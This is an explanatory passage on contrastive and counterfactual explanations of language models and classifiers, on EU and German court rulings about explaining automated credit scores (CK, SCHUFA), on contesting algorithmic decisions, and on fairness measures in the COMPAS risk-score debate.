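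Yin and Neubig tested the explanations on 12 types of sentence in which grammar determines which earlier word should matter, as "sketch" does above. Contrastive explanations generally ranked that word higher than ordinary explanations did, especially when it was far from the word the model had to choose. Ordinary explanations sometimes did no better than random numbers. But the test relies on the model following the grammatical rule. If GPT-2 had found the right verb in some other way, a faithful explanation would have scored poorly.

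### Can people use the explanations?

Yin and Neubig then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict GPT-2's choices. The students saw the beginning of a sentence and two easily confused words, and had to say which word the model was more likely to have chosen. Some also saw an explanation of the choice. GPT-2 was right in half of the cases, so always picking the correct word would have predicted its choice only half the time. The table shows how many of the 4,000 predictions were accurate.

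| Explanation | All cases | GPT-2 was right | GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Adding the foil improved students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, roughly a dozen more correct predictions out of 800. Yin and Neubig report that the improvement is statistically significant after allowing for differences between students and between word pairs, but in a simple comparison of the totals, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. When GPT-2 was wrong, even students with contrastive explanations did little better than guessing. Students rated 64.9% of the contrastive erasure explanations useful, compared with 46.5% of the ordinary ones, which is more enthusiasm than the accuracy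 results justify.

### Keeping only what separates two labels

A foil can also narrow down the model's internal representation of a text. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, studied classifiers that choose among several labels. Such a classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, h, and has a list of weights, w, for each label. The label's score is w · h, which means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Only the difference between two lists of weights,

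u = w(fact) − w(foil),

matters for the choice between two labels. The method therefore keeps the part of h that lies in the direction of u and discards the rest:

C(h) = [(u · h) / (u · u)] u.

Suppose a classifier guesses people's jobs from short biographies and represents one biography as h = (3, 4). The weights are (2, 1) for "dentist" and (1, 1) for "surgeon", so the scores are 10 and 7. The difference between the weights is u = (1, 0), and projecting h onto u gives (3, 0). The new scores are 6 and 3, which are still 3 apart. The method removed the second number in h, which added 4 to both scores. That number might reflect medical vocabulary, which would help explain why the classifier chose "dentist" over "accountant" but not why it chose "dentist" over "surgeon".

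The projection itself is just another list of numbers. To connect it with something a person can understand, Jacovi and colleagues removed a word or a concept from the input or its representation and measured

p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)]

before and after, where p is the model's probability for a label. A large drop means that the model used the missing feature to choose the fact over that foil. This measure would be the same without the projection, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores, which the projection preserves. In practice, then, the method is close to Yin and Neubig's.

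One test used the same sentence-pair task as UNMASK, with the labels "follows", "contradicts" and "neither". Jacovi and colleagues found that when the classifier predicted "follows", removing information about shared words reduced the measure by 0.433 if the alternative was "neither", but by only 0.006 if it was "contradicts". This is probably because sentences that share all their main words often contradict each other but are rarely unrelated.

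A classifier that assigned real biographies to one of 27 professions used names and pronouns in a similarly selective way. When the researchers masked the names and pronouns in biographies it had labelled "paralegal", the measure fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points against "attorney" but only 0.02 points against "composer". Only 9% of the paralegals in the data were men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. An analyst who compared "paralegal" only with "composer" would have missed this use of gender.

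Even if removing a concept has little effect, the model may still have used it. The removal technique works on the last layer and removes only information that a linear formula could detect, so it can miss earlier uses of the concept.

### Editing a text until the label changes

Instead of highlighting words, one can rewrite them. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, developed a program that makes small edits to a text until a classifier gives the label the user asked about. It is a counterfactual explanation with a chosen foil, and works in two stages:

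1. Train a second model, the editor, to fill gaps in texts. The gaps replace the words that most affect the classifier, and the editor sees the label that the finished text should have.
2. Blank out part of the text to be explained, give the editor the foil as the label, and run the classifier on the results. Search for the smallest share of blanks that works, and continue from the most promising edits if none has changed the label yet.

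The program changed the classifier's label for all the film reviews in the test by editing 17% of the words, for 99.2% of the internet discussion group messages by editing 26%, and for 91.5% of the answers to reading-comprehension questions by editing 33%. On 76 film reviews that people had also edited, the program changed 17.9% of the words and the people changed 14.9%. But the program changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. The people were trying to change what the review said, while the program only had to change the classifier's output.

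One review praised a film's characters and acting and ended with "7/10". When Ross and colleagues' editing program changed the rating to "4/10" and left all the praise in place, the classifier switched from "positive" to "negative". The researchers then looked at 902 reviews with very small edits and found that ratings were among the items the program replaced unusually often.

Another edit helped explain a mistake. In a story, Mark takes a frightening flight in George's plane and thanks him for "those two trips", his first and his last. The classifier answered that Mark had flown twice. It switched to the correct answer, "only once", when the program changed "trips" to "tricks" and altered the rest of the joke. A developer could reasonably suspect that the classifier does not understand jokes, and test it on other jokes.

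The search took about 15 seconds per film review. The program checks that each edit it reports changes the label, but a smaller edit might also change it.

### Asking the model to write its own counterfactual

A user can also ask the language model what would have changed its answer, and the model can reply with an edited version of the text. This is quick and needs no second program, but the model may be wrong about its own behaviour. Researchers therefore measure an edit's validity by giving the edited text back to the model, preferably in a new conversation, and checking whether it gives the intended answer.

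In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models on six datasets. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the largest, produced valid edits for 94% of film-review sentences but only 13% of school maths problems, and most of the other models managed less than 10% on the maths. In one example, a Llama model had to revise a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer would become 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when it solved the problem afresh. Such failures are partly due to poor arithmetic, so they exaggerate how little the models know about their own decisions.

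The new conversation matters because the original request contains the answer the edit was supposed to produce. When that request was still visible, Mistral Small 24B's validity on the maths problems rose from 0% to 86%, presumably because the model repeated that answer.

Validity alone is also too easy a test. A model can turn a negative review into a positive one by rewriting all of it, but that reveals little about which words mattered. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) therefore used simple tables of data in which they could find the closest valid edit exactly. In one task, a model judged whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers recorded the model's answers for all 1,600 permitted combinations, then asked it to edit each house's details so that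 its answer would change.

The researchers measured an edit's size by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results. The excess is the edit's size minus the size of the smallest edit that would have worked. One unnecessary bedroom adds about 0.06 to the excess. The table gives the results for houses, first when the researchers asked for any counterfactual and then when they asked for the smallest one.

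| Model | Any edit: valid | Any edit: excess | Smallest edit: valid | Smallest edit: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40.3% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19.3% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.9% | 0.37 | 18.4% | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 77.5% | 0.30 | 21.4% | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10.3% | 0.01 |

When the models weren't asked for small edits, they made far larger changes than necessary. When o3 had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest one allowed in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum value for every other feature. This is like telling the refused loan applicant that a millionaire would have been approved. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most edits were too small to alter the answer. The low excess in the last column covers only valid edits, many of which started from houses already close to the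 cut-off. Across all three tasks, no model found the smallest valid edit more than 32% of the time.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The models that reason at length before answering could almost always tell which of four houses was closest to another, so they understood the measure of distance. The models' answers were also stable enough to predict. In a similar task about incomes, 91.4% of Llama's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

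The 30 chains of reasoning that researchers read from DeepSeek-R1 70B suggest a better explanation, which is that the model compared candidate edits without trying to predict its own answer to each one. Telling it to predict its answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

### Do larger models know themselves better?

In a later experiment on ordinary text, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on a yes-or-no version of the sentence-pair task. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The table shows some of the models' results on the film reviews. For the last two columns, the researchers asked the model to list the words behind its decision first and then change only those.

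| Model | Valid | Share of text changed | Valid, words listed first | Share changed, words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 50% | 3.5% | 17% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 30% | 93.5% | 14% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 12% | 89.4% | 8% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 27% | 80.9% | 23% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 22% | 82.9% | 11% |

When Qwen 72B listed the words first, its edits were half as large, but their validity fell by 11 points. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes explanations look better while making them less faithful. In their results, however, only the three largest Qwen models made smaller but less often valid edits on both tasks. With film reviews, the larger Llama models made edits that were both smaller and more often valid. Average validity across all models and both tasks was about the same with the list (63%) as without it (62%).

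These results look better than those for house prices, but the task is easier. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" will change almost any model's classification of a review, so a model can succeed using general knowledge of language. Nobody knows how much smaller the edits could have been. The range of model sizes also matters. Kalyvas and colleagues included models so small that they could barely do the task, whereas Mayne and colleagues compared more capable models and saw no clear link between general ability and success. All of these models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may do better.

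### Testing the edit instead of trusting it

Since a single attempt often fails, *iFlip* (2026) lets a language model revise its edit several times. After each attempt, the model receives feedback, including the classifier's confidence and the words that most affected the output. This method balanced validity and small edits better than three earlier methods. The improvement comes from testing the edits, as in MiCE, so it doesn't require the model to predict its own behavior any better.

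*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used experiments of this kind to explain unexpected behaviour in real conversations. For example, the language model Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts for a short program that produced random whole numbers from 2 to 11. An investigating model generated the hypothesis that the program's labels "max" and "min" were misleading, since they did not mark the real limits. After the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma gave the wrong range in only one of 30 attempts.

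The researchers then trained two Qwen models on the results of many such experiments. The models were given one of their own answers and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change their behaviour. Both became much better at this, including on types of conversation that were not in the training data, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted the Qwen models' behaviour from the same conversations. In a separate test with two smaller models, each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as its own. Training can therefore improve self-prediction, but the tests showed no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own answers. A user who can run the model again is better off trying the edit than asking the model about it.

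### When the explanation has the wrong foil

An explanation that names a foil, the output to compare against, leaves out the reasons that both outputs share. This is useful only if the user had that foil in mind, and many methods choose the foil for her. The tests of MiCE, for example, used the label with the second-highest probability. That choice is always right when there are only two labels, but when there are more, the user may have meant a different one.

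An explanation without a stated foil doesn't avoid the problem. When Jacovi and colleagues examined a classifier's mistakes on sentence pairs, the words highlighted without a foil usually matched those highlighted for one particular foil. In one pair, the first sentence described men in jerseys trying to score a goal, and the second said that some men in jerseys were watching a match in a bar. The classifier wrongly answered "neither". The word "bar" is a good reason to reject "follows", since the first sentence doesn't mention a bar. But a user who expected "contradicts" would be baffled, because men playing football are not in a bar, so the explanation would seem to her to support "contradicts".

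Guessing the wrong foil matters more when it differs greatly from the one the user has in mind. If she wonders why GPT-2 wrote "black" rather than "white" and the explanation compares "black" with "red", she will probably learn the same thing. If she wonders why it wrote "barking" rather than "walking" and the explanation compares "barking" with "crying", it will point to "dog" in the prompt, when the word that answers her question is "stop". Yin and Neubig's students always saw both words, so their results don't show how often people notice such a mismatch. A program can reduce the risk by displaying the foil it used and letting the user choose another.

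## What European courts require a credit scorer to explain

In some cases, EU law requires a company that refuses someone a contract to explain the decision. The leading judgment concerns a phone contract worth about €10 a month.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, whom the courts call CK, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. CK asked the agency for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

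Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information, but the agency objected that it was a trade secret. In 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the law. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce that judgment, but the city decided that the agency had already told her enough. When she appealed, Vienna's administrative court noticed that, according to the information CK had received, her creditworthiness was very good, yet the agency's check had ruled out even €10 a month. The explanation did not seem to describe the calculation that had led to the refusal. The court asked the EU Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

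The Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to produce her credit profile. She has to be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how, even if the calculation is complex. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

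### Which question the Court addressed

The Court's ruling mainly concerns the question of why the model gave this output rather than another. The judges suggested that a national court could accept an explanation that tells the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term or require companies to provide one.

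The word "actually" adds a requirement of faithfulness. An agency can't satisfy the Court with a plausible story about how credit scores generally work.

The ruling does less to address whether a model relies on the patterns it should. CK might notice an absurd factor once she knows which data the agency used, but the agency does not have to show that each factor is a sound predictor of payment. The ruling does even less to address bias, because the explanation concerns only CK's own data.

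The Court derived the duty to explain from the right to contest an automated decision, which Article 22(3) of the GDPR grants. A person who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can hardly argue against it.

### Who decides what is secret

Austrian law generally allowed companies to withhold information that would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice rejected any such general rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would include other people's data.

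This takes the decision away from the company, which has an interest in secrecy. It doesn't guarantee that the person will see everything, and it can be slow. CK first won in court more than five years before the ruling.

### The SCHUFA judgments

Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, sells scores to banks, shops and phone companies. It compares the data it holds on a person with groups of people who had similar data in the past. SCHUFA computes a general score for each person. According to LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, a general score of 90% would mean that the person belongs to a group that meets 90% of its payment obligations.

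For a long time, rejected customers had nobody to complain to, because the bank blamed the score and SCHUFA, the German credit scorer, said the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that computing a score is an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. But customers still had to prove how the bank had used the score.

Four people who had received letters from SCHUFA in 2023 sued for better explanations. One typical letter listed the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies about a man over the previous year, with a mark such as "++" for each type of data. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that his estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across inquiries from the same bank, and that the letter did not explain why.

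The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to explain more. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set aside those orders and sent all four cases back to Dresden. SCHUFA won its appeals, but Rijo (2026) points out in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the written reasons are much less favourable to the company than the result.

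SCHUFA won mainly because the Dresden court had not examined whether the scores had harmed anyone. Under the judgments, a person has a right to the explanation only if another company relied heavily on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The federal judges also found two of the claimants' demands too vague. One was for the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly", and the other was for the score's "Aussagekraft", roughly how informative it is to a lender.

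If a score decided the matter, the 2023 letters were inadequate. SCHUFA must explain how it marks each type of data, such as past payment problems or length of credit history, and how it weights the types against each other. It must also explain obvious puzzles, such as why scores differ widely. It doesn't have to reveal the full formula, but it can't refuse to explain the weights simply by calling them a trade secret.

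The judges also made it easier to prove that a score mattered. A claimant needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that a rejection followed at about the same time. The courts then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Six higher regional courts had demanded more from claimants.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can inspect the calculation only after they have lost a loan or a flat because of it. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to find an error in time. The right may not cover the general score at all. SCHUFA says it computes this score only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to companies. The Dresden court now has to check whether that is true.

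The weights also don't quite address the question in the EU Court's hint because, like a feature attribution, they don't show what change would have got an applicant the loan. SCHUFA may not know either, because the bank sets the cut-off. SCHUFA can say how different data would have changed the score, but usually only the bank can say whether the new score would have been high enough.

### Other rights to an explanation

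Two newer EU laws place the duty on the company that makes the final decision. The table compares them with the GDPR and with the notices that American lenders send.

| Rule | Who explains | When | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever is responsible for the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | On request, if the decision is solely automated and has serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic, and the significance and expected consequences for the person |
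| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | On request, if the credit check involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the AI system | On request, if a decision based on a listed high-risk system has serious effects | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
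| US Regulation B | The lender | After a refusal, whether or not a computer was involved | The specific principal reasons |

Article 18(8) has applied since 20 November 2026, through each country's legislation. It covers more decisions than the GDPR because the right applies even when a loan officer is involved. It also entitles consumers to give their view and to have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. But it would probably not have helped CK, because the directive does not treat an ordinary phone contract with monthly payments as credit.

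The AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one, so it may add little for loans. The Act's general date of application, which includes Article 86, was 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest. The proposed delay covered Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III also contains the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so a lender could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until those rules apply.

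Germany also has a new provision on scoring, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. According to *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), by the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, the provision creates an exception to the GDPR's general ban on solely automated decisions. A credit bureau still needs a separate legal basis for using personal data.

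In the United States, a lender must either state the principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that he can ask for them. "Your score was too low" is not specific enough, but the official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant, such as "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An American applicant is more likely than a German one to receive some reasons, because he doesn't have to show that the decision was automated, but a German whose score was decisive can demand a fuller explanation.

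### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

European lawmakers and judges treat an explanation as a step towards contesting a decision. Contestability is a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. It differs from recourse, where the person accepts the decision and changes something about herself.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanations give people very little to contest with. They start from the lender's own standard. The lender wants to approve an applicant if

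p(x) > τ,

where x stands for the applicant's features, p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features will repay, and τ is the cut-off. But the lender doesn't know p, and its records may be wrong. It really approves the applicant if

p̂(x̃) > τ,

where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the recorded data.

A refusal can therefore be wrong in fact, because the applicant would have repaid, or wrong on the evidence, because p(x) is above the cut-off but the model or the records made it look lower. Freiesleben and colleagues also define two weaker findings. The model may have made a wrong decision about someone similar to the applicant, or it may only have estimated a similar person's probability inaccurately. Neither is a good reason to reverse the applicant's refusal, since almost every model makes some such errors.

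Their argument that explanations establish only the weaker findings goes as follows:

1. An explanation describes what the model does. To find an error, a person has to compare it with a belief about what the model should do.
2. One such belief is that very similar people should receive the same decision. A counterfactual explanation can reveal a violation, because it describes a similar person whom the model would approve.
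3. Even if the belief is correct, the model may have been right to refuse the applicant and wrong to approve the similar person.
4. Another belief is that a feature should count in a particular direction. For instance, asking for a larger loan should not make approval more likely. LIME can reveal that the model gives the feature the opposite weight.
5. This shows that some of the model's probabilities are wrong, but they may still be on the correct side of the cut-off.

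A small example shows that steps 3 and 5 are possible. Suppose x is a number between 0 and 1 that equals the true probability of repayment, and the cut-off is 0.5. The lender should approve everyone above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the probability as 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75.

An applicant at 0.20 is refused, and she learns from a counterfactual explanation that the model would approve someone at 0.26. Both should be refused, so she is right that they should get the same decision, but the error is the approval at 0.26. For an applicant at 0.60, LIME correctly shows that a higher x lowers the model's estimate. The estimate should move in the other direction, but the model still correctly approves him and everyone within 0.1 of him.

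A more realistic case comes from 1,000 old German credit records. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan size a positive weight. Most people would suspect an error, but the applicant still could not tell whether he should have been approved.

That case shows what can happen but not how often it does, because the researchers picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. They had also let the tree grow without limit, and it classified only 68.0% of the test cases correctly. A lender that approved everyone would have been right more often, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks.

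The argument is less convincing for a third method, Anchors, which looks for conditions that are enough to determine the model's decision. For example, the model might refuse nearly everyone who has an empty checking account and wants a loan for more than 31 months. This may conflict with a belief that certain facts, such as large savings, are sufficient for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues again conclude that the error may concern somebody else, but the person in their example does not meet the conditions in the belief. If an applicant does meet conditions that really are sufficient for approval, her refusal is wrong on the evidence, but the belief proves this without the explanation.

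### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own decision. The first is about the model, the second about the records, and the third about facts the lender never considered.

Some choices developers make when they train a model reflect knowledge of lending, but others are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions for particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

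For instance, the invented bank from the loan example scored an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 16 and one year in his job at −0.8, and refused him. Suppose another formula had predicted past repayments just as well:

score = 0.05 × income + 0.1 × years employed − 0.02 × debt − 1.2.

It gives the same man 1.5 + 0.1 − 0.32 − 1.2 = 0.08, which is just enough for approval.

A lender could train 100 such models with the same procedure and count their decisions. Suppose 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve him. If he should be refused, 30 models are wrong about him, and if he should be approved, 70 are wrong. Either way, a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general, this minimum is the smaller of the two shares:

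chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

The lender must choose the models without looking at the applicant's data, because otherwise it could pick ones that happen to agree about him. With only a few models, the count tends to understate the disagreement.

The 30% is the chance of error before anyone knows which model the bank will use, but the applicant already knows that his bank's model produced a refusal. If refusal is the right decision, that model is correct and the 30 models that disagreed are wrong. The formula therefore doesn't show that his own refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. The disagreement does show that his result depended partly on an arbitrary choice. That is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest.

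### Wrong data and neglected facts

The man has a stronger case if the bank's data are wrong. If he had been in his job for four years rather than the one year recorded, the bank's own formula would give him 0.1, and he would qualify. The bank could hardly object without questioning the model it uses for everyone else.

To make this argument, he has to see the data the bank used and find out what the model would have decided with the correct values. Some errors are hard to discover any other way. For example, a bank may have attached a court record to the wrong person because two people share a name.

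The last kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the model leaves out. If a program accuses a student of cheating, she might produce her early drafts and handwritten notes. The program may have judged correctly from the exam answers alone, but its conclusion no longer holds once a teacher considers the drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, considering more evidence does not make decisions wrong more often, provided that the decision-maker uses it as well as possible.

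That condition is hard to meet. The bank's formula has no term for savings, so if the refused man reports €20,000 in savings, an employee has to judge how much this improves his chances. Applicants will also tend to report only facts that help them, and the employee has to allow for what they may have left out. This kind of evidence therefore usually leads to a negotiation rather than a proof.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. The case is strongest for evidence of wrong data, since the regulation lets people see and correct their data. The EU Court's hint about explaining the effect of different data also comes close to letting them test a correction. People may also give their point of view on an automated decision, which would let them add neglected facts.

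The right to learn about conflicting models is much more doubtful, at least in Germany. In the SCHUFA cases, the Federal Court of Justice held that the right to an explanation does not cover information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. How often equally good models would have disagreed seems to be information of that kind.

### Asking the model more than once

Huang and Grote defend counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (August 2026). They set a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues, holding that information makes a decision contestable if it gives a person a sufficient basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. They also consider counterfactuals practical because they are easy to produce, work with any model and require no knowledge of statistics.

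Even so, they agree that a single counterfactual is an inefficient way to find errors. In the loan example, suppose the refused man had no debts and the bank had confused him with someone who owed €16,000. With a debt of 0, he would have scored exactly 0 and qualified. But he would learn only from the nearest counterfactual that he needed 2.7 more years in his job, which would give him no reason to check the record of his debts.

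Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes they choose. The man could enter a debt of 0 and learn that the bank would have approved him. But he would first have to suspect that the record was wrong, so he would also need a list of the data the bank had used. With both, he could show that the bank had refused him the loan because of the error.

This is close to the access Freiesleben and colleagues recommend for finding wrong data. The two papers differ more on whether to call it an improved counterfactual explanation or something beyond explanation than on what applicants need. Neither paper tested its proposal on people contesting real decisions.

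The limit on the number of questions matters to the lender because someone could work out the invented bank's formula from exact scores for a few well-chosen applications. Answering only "approved" or "refused" would reveal less. Under the procedure in CK's case, a lender still worried about its trade secrets could ask a court or a data protection authority to decide how much to reveal.

Applicants could also change the sex entered on the form and see whether the decision changed. A different decision would give them strong grounds for a complaint, but even if the decision stayed the same, the bank could still be treating women and men differently through a proxy.

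## Whether risk scores treat groups fairly: COMPAS and Amsterdam's welfare check

Changing the sex on a loan application tests only one decision. Most complaints of bias are about many decisions, and people disagree about how to compare them. The best-known disagreement began in May 2016 over COMPAS, a program from the American company Northpointe that estimates each defendant's risk of committing another crime on a scale from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, judges used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

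The news organisation ProPublica matched COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 with later criminal records and concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. "Higher risk" means a score of 5 or more, and "reoffended" means a new arrest within two years.

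| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Rated higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |

There are three common standards for judging such figures:

- *Equal selection rates* (also known as demographic parity) means that the model puts the same share of each group in the higher-risk class.
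- *Equal error rates* (equalised odds) means that the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Here, the false positive rate is the share of people rated higher risk among those who don't reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share rated low risk among those who do.
- *Equal predictive value* means that people rated higher risk go on to reoffend equally often in each group.

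COMPAS clearly failed the first two and came close to meeting the last. ProPublica emphasised the errors, reporting that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the program was unbiased because it was right about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who use the scores, but looks very different to the people wrongly classified as future criminals.

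*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many people who reoffended in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The true predictive values are therefore lower than those in the table. The error rates hardly change, because each one describes only people who reoffended or only people who did not, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

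### Why the measures conflict

Both sides had their figures right, and no better program could have fully satisfied both. Suppose a score has a predictive value of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people and misses 40% of the reoffenders in each. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people who reoffend.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
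| Reoffenders rated higher risk (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone rated higher risk, if 60% of them reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People wrongly rated higher risk | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The selection rates differ too, at 50% and 30%. In general,

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m),

where p is the base rate, v is the predictive value and m is the share of reoffenders that the score misses. If v and m are the same in both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the score never wrongly rates anyone as higher risk. The developer could lower the first group's rate to 0.17 without changing its predictive value, but the score would then miss 74% of that group's reoffenders.

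If COMPAS had a predictive value of 0.6 and missed 40% of reoffenders in both groups, the base rates in ProPublica's data would give false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The real gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

The base rates themselves may be unfair because they count arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference between the groups. A score with equal predictive value would then predict arrests equally well for both groups, but a judge wants to know the risk of crime.

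Which measure matters most depends on what happens to people with high scores. If they go to jail, a false positive takes away an innocent person's freedom. If they get help with housing or addiction, people whose risk the program underestimates miss out.

### One person's score and a group's error rate

Suppose a complete and faithful explanation of a defendant's score is that he is 22 and has four previous arrests. The explanation would be the same whether the program wrongly gave higher-risk ratings to 45% or 23% of the people in his group who did not reoffend. He also can't learn from it whether the program is wrong about him, since that depends on what he does over the next two years.

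Giving everyone the same explanation doesn't show whether a risk score treats groups fairly. A court could use the rule that anyone with two or more previous arrests is higher risk, which is easy to read and doesn't mention race. But suppose 40% of the people in one group who won't reoffend have two or more previous arrests, compared with 17% in another group. Those percentages are the rule's false positive rates, and the court can find them only by checking the records of many people.

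ProPublica measured the disparity without any explanation of the scores. Northpointe disclosed that its formula included education and whether a defendant had a job, but, ProPublica reported, it did not share the specific calculations. ProPublica could not find out why the scores differed, which is a question explanations can help answer.

### Looking for the cause of a disparity

ProPublica partly accounted for differences between defendants with a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, previous offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. According to that model, a man aged 25 to 45 who had no previous offences, faced a felony charge and did not reoffend had about an 18% chance of a higher-risk rating if he was white and 26% if he was Black. This does not prove that the program used race, because the two men might still have given different answers about school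 and work, and those answers could be proxies for race.

When the formula is known, one can trace a gap to particular features. The invented bank from the loan example computes

score = 0.04 × income + 0.3 × years employed − 0.05 × debt − 1.5.

Suppose men who apply earn 42 on average, owe 11 and have been in their jobs for 6 years, while women earn 38, owe 9 and have been in theirs for 4. The average scores are 1.43 and 0.77, a gap of 0.66. Income adds 0.16 to the gap and years employed adds 0.60, while women's lower debts reduce it by 0.10. Years employed is therefore the feature to investigate, and the bank could check whether it predicts repayment as well for women who took a career break as for everyone else. If it does not, the formula undervalues those women.

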